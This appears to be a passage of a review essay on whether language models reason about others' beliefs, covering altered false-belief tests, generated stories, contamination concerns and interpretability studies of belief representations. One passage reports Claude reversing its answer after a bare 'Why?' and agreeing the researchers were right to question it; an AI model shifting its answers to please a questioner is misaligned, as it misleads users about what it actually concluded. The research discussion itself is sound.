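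Ullman tried one story for each alteration, and small details affected the results. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 answered that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, but when the text said that she was delighted to find the bag and asked what she loved eating, "popcorn" became the more likely answer (58% to 36%). Adding an extra space before one sentence reversed that order, which shouldn't happen if the model had worked out what Sam could see.

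Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, its 99% score doesn't mean that it has almost learned to multiply. It has probably memorised the answers to the easy questions.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) followed with a larger evaluation on six tasks and concluded that models had some theory of mind abilities, but that these were far from robust. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Tested on many stories with transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% correctly. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the misleading label was drawing the models to the wrong one.

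### Finding the missing step

The multiplication example depends on the harder question testing the same ability as the easy ones. The question 213 × 261 does, but the transparent-bag story also requires knowing what people can see through plastic. A model that lacks this knowledge could fail even if it reasons well about beliefs.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to locate the step that models were missing. They took 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels, spelled out one inference at a time, and collected 20 answers per story from each model. In one story, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. These are the percentages of correct answers:

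| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| It is see-through | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| She reads, looks and recognises what it says | – | 27.1 |
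| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | – | 55.7 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 usually answered correctly only when told that she recognised the contents. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label had little effect, so the improvement didn't come just from the extra words between the label and the question.

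Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the sentences they added made the stories no more like the ones it had probably read. That seems right, but the phrase "recognises what is inside" nearly states what Anna believes. GPT-4 then only had to use this information instead of the label, which is much easier than working out her belief from what she could see.

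Researchers also disagree about what the missing step is. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take the result to mean that models know too little about the physical world, not that they can't represent beliefs. Pi and colleagues regard inferring that a person recognises what they look at as part of theory of mind. Their view is more useful for questions about blame, because someone judging Dad at the muddy table first has to work out what he noticed. A model that can't do that will misjudge him even if the rest of its reasoning is good.

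### The same alterations three years later

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness* tested newer models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without written reasoning) on new stories based on Ullman's alterations. The stories replaced the popcorn with children's toys in a shoe box marked "nike shoes", and the cat with a flower. Each alteration had only one story, usually with two questions, and each answer could earn a full mark, half a mark or nothing.

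Most of the alterations had become easy for the models. Ten questions remained after excluding the transparent containers and the change from "in" to "on" in the story about the moved flower. Claude with reasoning scored 10, R1 and Grok 3 mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. GPT-5's only complete failure among these was on a question about which way a driver who can't read would turn at a signpost. The story gives no way of knowing the answer.

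Claude without reasoning scored 7, including a half mark for a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes the label himself and then reads "nike shoes". Its first answer was that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked only "Why?", it changed its answer and explained that he had just put the toys in there. This suggests that it could reason correctly about Jake but didn't always do so. The question may also have served as a hint that the first answer was wrong, since Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question it.

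No model fully solved either of the two remaining alterations. GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers, and the others got zero. All the models scored zero on the story in which Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude described this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It didn't consider that a person entering the room could see the flower on the suitcase.

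The paper suggests that people find these stories easy because they picture the scene, and that a model has to reach the same conclusion through several steps of reasoning. Claude's remark fits a simpler explanation, that it recognised a famous type of story and gave the usual answer. But the new story is also less clear than Ullman's version, in which John looks around the room before the question. The rewritten story leaves this out but still says Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a reader could reasonably think the question is about what he expects as he comes through the door.

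This would be easy to check by restoring the missing sentence. With only one story for each alteration, a single unclear sentence can make a whole group of models seem unable to reason about what people see.

### Stories written by a program

Rewriting famous stories by hand yields only a few new ones, which still resemble the originals. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, instead generated stories with a program called StorySim. The tester specifies a few events, such as Bob and Alice meeting in a room, Bob seeing Alice go to another room, and Alice later moving again without his knowledge. The program fills the rest of the story with other characters walking in and out of rooms at random, and the model has to say where Bob thinks Alice is.

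GPT-4 and R1 answered every question correctly when StorySim reproduced the Sally and Anne story exactly. On random stories that also had five events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim's questions. The models' lower scores probably reflect some reliance on a familiar story, but the random stories also differed in other ways. They were about people changing rooms rather than a hidden toy, and the models had to apply an explicit rule about who could see whom.

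Getachew and Saparov also used stories of 100 events each to compare questions about beliefs with questions about facts that had the same answer. The belief question was "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" and the factual question was where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models all did far worse on the belief question, and GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4 by only nine points.

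This is a clever comparison because a model that has lost track of the story should do badly on both questions. However, only the question about facts identifies the event to look for. To answer the question about beliefs, the model must work out that this event matters, which involves both reasoning about what Bob and Charlie saw and searching a long text.

The wrong answers give some direct evidence of a shortcut. A common wrong answer was the first room the characters had been in together, even if Bob had later seen Alice go somewhere else. When Getachew and Saparov analysed the errors of three models on second-order questions, o3-mini made this mistake far more often than GPT-4 or R1. Of the models they tested, o3-mini was the best on questions about one person's belief but the worst on second-order questions.

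Other failures had little to do with shortcuts. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information. R1 usually worked through the story sensibly but kept writing that its notes might be wrong and starting again until it ran out of space. Counting all of these as wrong will exaggerate how often models take shortcuts.

### Acting on someone else's beliefs

Recent models had more encouraging results in a game that doesn't reward a fixed habit. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models and 10 people on short scenes in which characters move objects between containers and go in and out of a room. At the end, someone has to name what is in one of the containers, and a right answer earns their team a point. Before that, the player can do nothing, or give up half a point to tell a character something or ask a question.

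Suppose the player's teammate saw a ball go into a box and then left. If someone has since replaced the ball with a banana, the player should tell the teammate, which raises the score from zero to half a point. If the ball is still there, or someone took it out and put it back, the player should say nothing and collect the full point. If the ball has been replaced in half the scenes, a player who always tells and a player who never tells both average half a point. A player who tracks the teammate's belief averages three quarters of a point.

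When models had to choose without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched or exceeded people in scenes that depended on what someone else knew. With written reasoning, even older models did well in those scenes. Recent models were still poor at recognising when their own information might be out of date, unless they could reason in writing first.

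Without reasoning, the models typically erred by telling things to a teammate who already knew them or to an opponent who was about to answer. This habit would go unnoticed in a test where every character needs to be told, but balancing the scenes stopped it from raising the score.

Ackerman then made the scenes harder in two ways. Adding irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects on models that couldn't write out their reasoning. Adding changes in what a character knew, while keeping the number of events the same, made some of these models perform worse. We would expect this if the models were tracking beliefs and sometimes made mistakes, but it is hard to explain if they were reacting to the scene's general appearance.

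The comparison with people is rough, because Ackerman recruited the ten participants through online groups about AI alignment and doesn't claim that they are typical. But the comparison between the balanced scenes matters more for telling reasoning from answer-matching, and it doesn't depend on who the participants were.

### New names don't make a new problem

A model can also seem to reason about a story because it has read the answer. The booklet task's scripts and marking guides are public, so they may well be in a model's training text. CoMMET's stories keep the booklet's structure. In the booklet, Marie's father picks the medium cookie because he can't see the large one. In CoMMET, Grandpa can't see the biggest apple, which isn't a new problem for a model that has learned the booklet's answer.

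Getachew and Saparov found that StorySim's stories shared no five-word sequences with a large collection of web pages, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the sentences. But checking for shared wording could miss a familiar plot retold in new words, and that is the main concern with CoMMET.

The problem gets worse once researchers publish the failures. A company can then train its model on the questions it got wrong, and the model will pass them next time without having learned to reason any better. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds a row after every mistake. They recommend testing openly available models that nobody updates between tests. Ullman foresaw this problem and declined to provide a systematic way of generating altered stories, though he apologised in a footnote for probably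 having made things harder for future researchers anyway.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness* used new stories because Ullman's had been public for nearly three years when it came out in January 2026. The models could still have learned the general pattern of his alterations. But they continue to have trouble with the transparent containers and the cat on the box, which were in Ullman's paper alongside the alterations they now handle well. If training on that paper had taught them the answers, we would expect them to get all of these right, so such training is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

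A tester who wants a new problem has to change which fact determines the answer. The version with Mia in Tom's boots does this, because Dad now has misleading evidence, whereas before he had only failed to see something. This version would also become less useful once published. A private set of such versions, or a program that generates them, would stay useful longer.

### What success is worth

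Kosinski's case for taking the models' success seriously is stronger than the popcorn example suggests. For the version of his study published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Each task had eight stories, including true-belief controls and reversed versions, and a model had to get all eight right to solve it. A model that followed a rule like "always no" or "characters never know" would have failed. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

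According to Kosinski, the result means that either the tests are valid and language models have a theory of mind, or the models don't have one and psychologists must reconsider tests they have relied on for decades. Kosinski accepts the first option.

Ullman thinks we can reject both. A test can be valid for children, who have heard far less language than a model has read, and still provide little evidence about the model. Similarly, the red-dot test can be useful for animals even though an engineer could program a robot to pass it.

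This is a good reason to ask more of a model than of a child, but on its own it would let a sceptic dismiss any success. Matched versions make the sceptic's objection testable, because the sceptic can say in advance which shortcut they think the model is using and which version should expose it. If the model passes that version, the sceptic needs a different explanation.

Keller and Eisenmann also reject the argument that successful models must have memorised patterns because they learn by predicting text. They think a simple goal can require sophisticated methods. For example, keeping track of what Sally has seen would help a model predict what she does next. This doesn't show that any particular model has learned to do so, but it means we can't settle the question by describing how the model was trained.

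Failures on altered stories are also open to dispute. Hu and colleagues point out that people do worse on these alterations too, as Strachan and colleagues found, although the models did worse still. People also use shortcuts. Most of us know 5 × 5 by heart, which doesn't mean we can't multiply. The important question is whether someone can manage when the shortcut stops working, and testers can judge this fairly only if they give people the same altered stories.

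The wording of some altered stories also misleads readers. In one, a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The expected answer is that she believes her boss, but "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused. A child watching the same events acted out with dolls wouldn't get that hint. Hu and colleagues give an extreme example of their own, where the story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the transparent bag. Readers may wonder why they need to know this and conclude that Sam must rely on the label. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the wording the same across matched versions, so that any misleading hint appears in all of them.

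Even a model that passes every version may do badly in a longer interaction. Ackerman reports that in a 2025 study by Riemer and colleagues, language models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a game with repeated rounds. Predicting what someone will do is different from adapting to them as they respond. Ackerman's game requires models to act on their predictions, but each scene is separate, so a model never has to deal with a teammate who remembers its earlier mistakes.

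## Evidence from inside the models

Two models could answer every version of the muddy-table story correctly in different ways. One might track what Dad believes separately from what happened, while the other might follow rules that no tester has thought of. Researchers have therefore started to examine what models compute between reading a story and answering.

### Probes and interventions

A language model turns each word of a story into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of layers. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, bring information from earlier words to later ones. The numbers at the end of the prompt determine the answer. Anyone who can download a model can record and change these numbers, which are its internal activity.

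A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's recorded internal activity. A researcher runs the model on many stories and trains the probe to tell from that activity alone whether, say, a character knows about a hidden object. If the probe also works on new stories, the activity contains that information or something closely related to it.

Finding information in a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. We can often tell from someone's accent where they grew up, but the accent doesn't determine what they say. To find out whether the information matters, a researcher has to change the activity and check whether the answer changes. "Steering" pushes the activity in a chosen direction, often one that a probe has found. "Patching" copies activity from one story into the model's processing of another.

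A single patching experiment, which copies activity from one run of a model into another, can give misleading results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the copied activity may not fit its new context, and that several parts of a model may do the same job. The evidence is stronger if copying the activity produces the behaviour, removing it stops the behaviour, and both effects hold for new examples.

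### Noor and the almond milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on stories from a collection called BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version ended with a statement about which milk was in the pitcher. For every attention head in Mistral-7B, a small open model, they trained one probe to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether Noor would believe it.

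Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most gave no information about Noor's belief, but some in the middle layers indicated it with over 80% accuracy.

Noor would accept "almond milk" only if she saw the swap, and "oat milk" only if she didn't. The probe just adds up weighted numbers, so it can't work out her answer from two separate facts (which milk is named and whether she saw the swap). Its success suggests that the model had already combined them. But there are only two kinds of milk, so the probe can't distinguish "she thinks it's oat milk" from "she's wrong about the milk".

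Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral-7B and another small model, DeepSeek-7B, while they answered questions about what characters believed. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| | "She believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| | "She believes it and it's false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
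| DeepSeek-7B | No steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| | "She believes it and it's false" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The third row shows that a successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses the information the probe finds. The direction that revealed the character's belief had no more effect on Mistral's answers than a random one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal about what was true overrode it.

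The direction that worked pushes the model towards treating the character as mistaken, whether or not she is, so some loss of accuracy on true beliefs is unsurprising. Mistral still got both versions of a story right almost twice as often, which suggests that it had information about what characters saw but gave it too little weight. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but hardly improved at getting both versions right. Similarly, o3-mini became better at false beliefs and worse at true ones when it reasoned for longer.

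The same direction also had a modest effect on questions about what the character would do. Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%, so the direction seems to be somewhat connected with belief across more than one form of question.

Later work broadly supports the probing result. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found attention heads that reveal both the truth and a character's belief in LLaVA-Next-Video, which also processes video. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bortoletto and colleagues found more reliable representations of belief in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. No failed replication of Zhu and colleagues' result seems to have been published.

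### How a model connects Bob with his beer

Probes and steering show that some of a model's activity is related to belief, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process for very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

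For a question about Bob and the bottle, Llama-3-70B goes through roughly these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activity at each name and container marks its place in the story. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first container.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activity at the word "beer" includes copies of both markers, as well as one for "first drink". These link Bob, the bottle and the beer.
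3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their markers also reach the end of the prompt. The model matches them with the copies at "beer" and retrieves "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first drink" to retrieve the word "beer".

The best evidence for the last two steps is a patching experiment. The model was asked a question whose answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The researchers copied in the model's activity from another story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied activity from the late layers, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activity in those layers evidently represented "the first drink", which the model then applied to the original story.

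Prakash and colleagues then added sentences about who could see whom. Bob doesn't normally know what is in Carla's cup, but adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the right answer from "unknown" to "coffee". The model creates a marker for that sentence and later matches it with a copy at the question, which lets it retrieve information about Carla. Between layers 24 and 31, patching either the sentence or the question alone had no effect, but patching both did, as we would expect if the two copies have to match. The retrieved information is probably the marker for Carla, but this can't be confirmed using stories with only two characters.

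No character in these stories has a false belief. The bottle does contain beer, and each character is either right about what is in a container or has no idea. The model could therefore be recording who did what and who was watching, without representing a belief that conflicts with the truth. The prompt also states the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories, which do include false beliefs, and this is important support for calling it belief tracking.

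The experiments used sets of 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also studied a model with 14 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, chosen because they were good at the task. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 31% of the time on stories that specified who could see whom, so findings from the larger models may not apply to small ones.

### Anna's blue cup

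Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models with 7 and 14 billion parameters a conflict between belief and reality: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then looked for the part of the models' internal activity that determined the answer.

One small part held the colour. Replacing it with the same part from another story changed the answer to that story's colour, as expected. But a part found using questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about the real cup, about 90% as strongly as a part found using questions about the real cup. The model seems to store both colours in the same way.

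The separation happened at the end of the question. When the researchers copied in some of the activity from a context about someone else's belief, the model stopped answering with the cup's real colour and gave the colour Anna believed it to be. It never gave the other person's colour, so the copied activity determined whose version the model reported but did not supply the colour itself. Removing this part of the activity from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

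In one of the models, a probe on the activity at the colour word perfectly distinguished Anna's belief from the truth. But the part of that activity that controlled the answer worked in much the same way for both, and something else selected between them. The probe result alone would have been misleading, because it suggests that the model stores the two separately.

This mechanism may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same models use a similar mechanism for fiction, pictures and hypothetical situations. A model might treat Anna's belief much as it would an out-of-date photograph of the cup. That would be enough to pass this test, but older autistic children who understand such photographs can still fail a test of false belief.

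Interventions on somewhat larger models have also shown how answers about nested beliefs go wrong. You et al. blocked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B from using individual paragraphs of a story. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the decisive event made its answer at least 160,000 times less probable. When a model had wrongly given a simpler belief, the paragraph supporting it usually mattered most. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the actual belief of the last person named. In the toy-shop story, this error would be to say that Leo thinks his mother thinks he wants the race car, because she really does think so. Several models made a similar mistake on CoMMET when they assumed Leo knew that his mother hadn't heard him.

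### A belief that doesn't affect the decision

All of these answers are about what someone believes. To judge blame or lying, a model must also draw a conclusion from that belief. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) tested a similar step in four small vision-language models, using scenes from a game in which one character holds a lever to keep a gate open for a traveller. The models had to say whether the character saw the traveller cross and whether the character should now let go of the lever.

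Probes predicted whether the character had seen the crossing with 78–94% accuracy. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their answers about what the character saw in 15–41% of scenes, depending on the model. The same steering changed the decision about the lever in at most 6% of scenes, and never in two of the models. The researchers conclude that the models represent the character's belief but don't use it to decide. That would be one explanation for why some models identify Mary as unaware of the mould but still condemn her.

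However, without steering, the models nearly always said not to let go, and none of twelve prompts fixed this. When a model can't do a task, we can't tell which information it would use if it could. Majumdar and colleagues have good evidence that these models ignore the belief, but we can learn little from the result about models that make the right decision.

### From belief to verdict

No published study seems to have traced a model's verdict on blame or reasonableness to a belief represented inside the model, and probably none has done so for verdicts on lying.

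The closest work is about whether a character did something intentionally. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person who caused it didn't care either way. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) found the same bias in three models after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions. They eliminated the bias by replacing the activity at one layer with activity from the version before fine-tuning. But that activity combines the results of all the layers up to that point, so replacing it doesn't isolate what caused the bias. The characters also know what will happen ("Bill knew his gadget would kill babies"), so the study can't show what difference a character's beliefs make.

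CoMMET's sticker story would be a good basis for a more direct experiment. The experimenter would run the model on the version in which Mrs. Green sees the sticker in Leo's pocket but still blames the wind, replace only its representation of her belief with the one from the original story, and ask three questions:

| | Where does she think it is? | Where is it? | Is she lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
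| Before the change | Leo's pocket | Leo's pocket | Yes |
| Verdict depends on her belief | Outside | Leo's pocket | No |
| Verdict ignores her belief | Outside | Leo's pocket | Yes |
| Change also affects the facts | Outside | Outside | No |

The last row shows the main danger. If the model now represents the sticker as actually being outside, it may clear Mrs. Green because what she said was true. Steele and colleagues' results make this quite likely, since changing the stored colour of Anna's cup affected answers about both her belief and the truth.

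The experimenter could avoid this by intervening earlier, where the model processes what Mrs. Green saw. But then a model could get the right verdict from the rule that anyone who saw what happened and says otherwise is lying, without representing her belief. To rule this out, the experimenter could check that the same intervention also works when she learns the truth another way, such as when Leo confesses. There is some reason to expect that it would, because Steele and colleagues found that the activity controlling beliefs stated in the text largely controlled inferred ones too.

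The experimenter should find the relevant activity in stories without wrongdoing, such as the one about Anna's cup. Otherwise, the intervention might just make the model more lenient. Asking whether Leo was lying would help check for this, because the answer should still be "yes". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) adds that a component that changes a moral answer may be responding to moral content, to any kind of norm, or just to a cue word. The experimenter should therefore vary the wording and include questions about etiquette as well as lying.

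The same design would work for fairness. An experimenter could ask the model whether it would be fair to punish the girl who ate her classmate's snack, then change only the model's representation of whose snack she thought it was. The model's verdict should change even though the snack still belongs to the classmate.

However, the model may not represent a belief that could be changed. Steele and colleagues think that models look up a belief when a question asks for it, and "Is she lying?" doesn't mention one. A probe could check whether Mrs. Green's belief is present while the model answers. If it is, and changing it affects what the model says she believes but not whether it says she is lying, the model probably doesn't base its verdict on that belief. The result would be hard to interpret if the model couldn't tell the two versions apart, as with the lever.

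Models that reason in writing are also harder to test this way, because a model that has already written "Mrs. Green doesn't know" can read it again after the intervention. The experimenter would have to change the written reasoning too or prevent the model from using it. Existing studies mostly use short, templated stories, and the sticker story might need simplifying before a small open model could answer reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 probably wouldn't need a simpler story, but only the companies that run them can change their internal activity.
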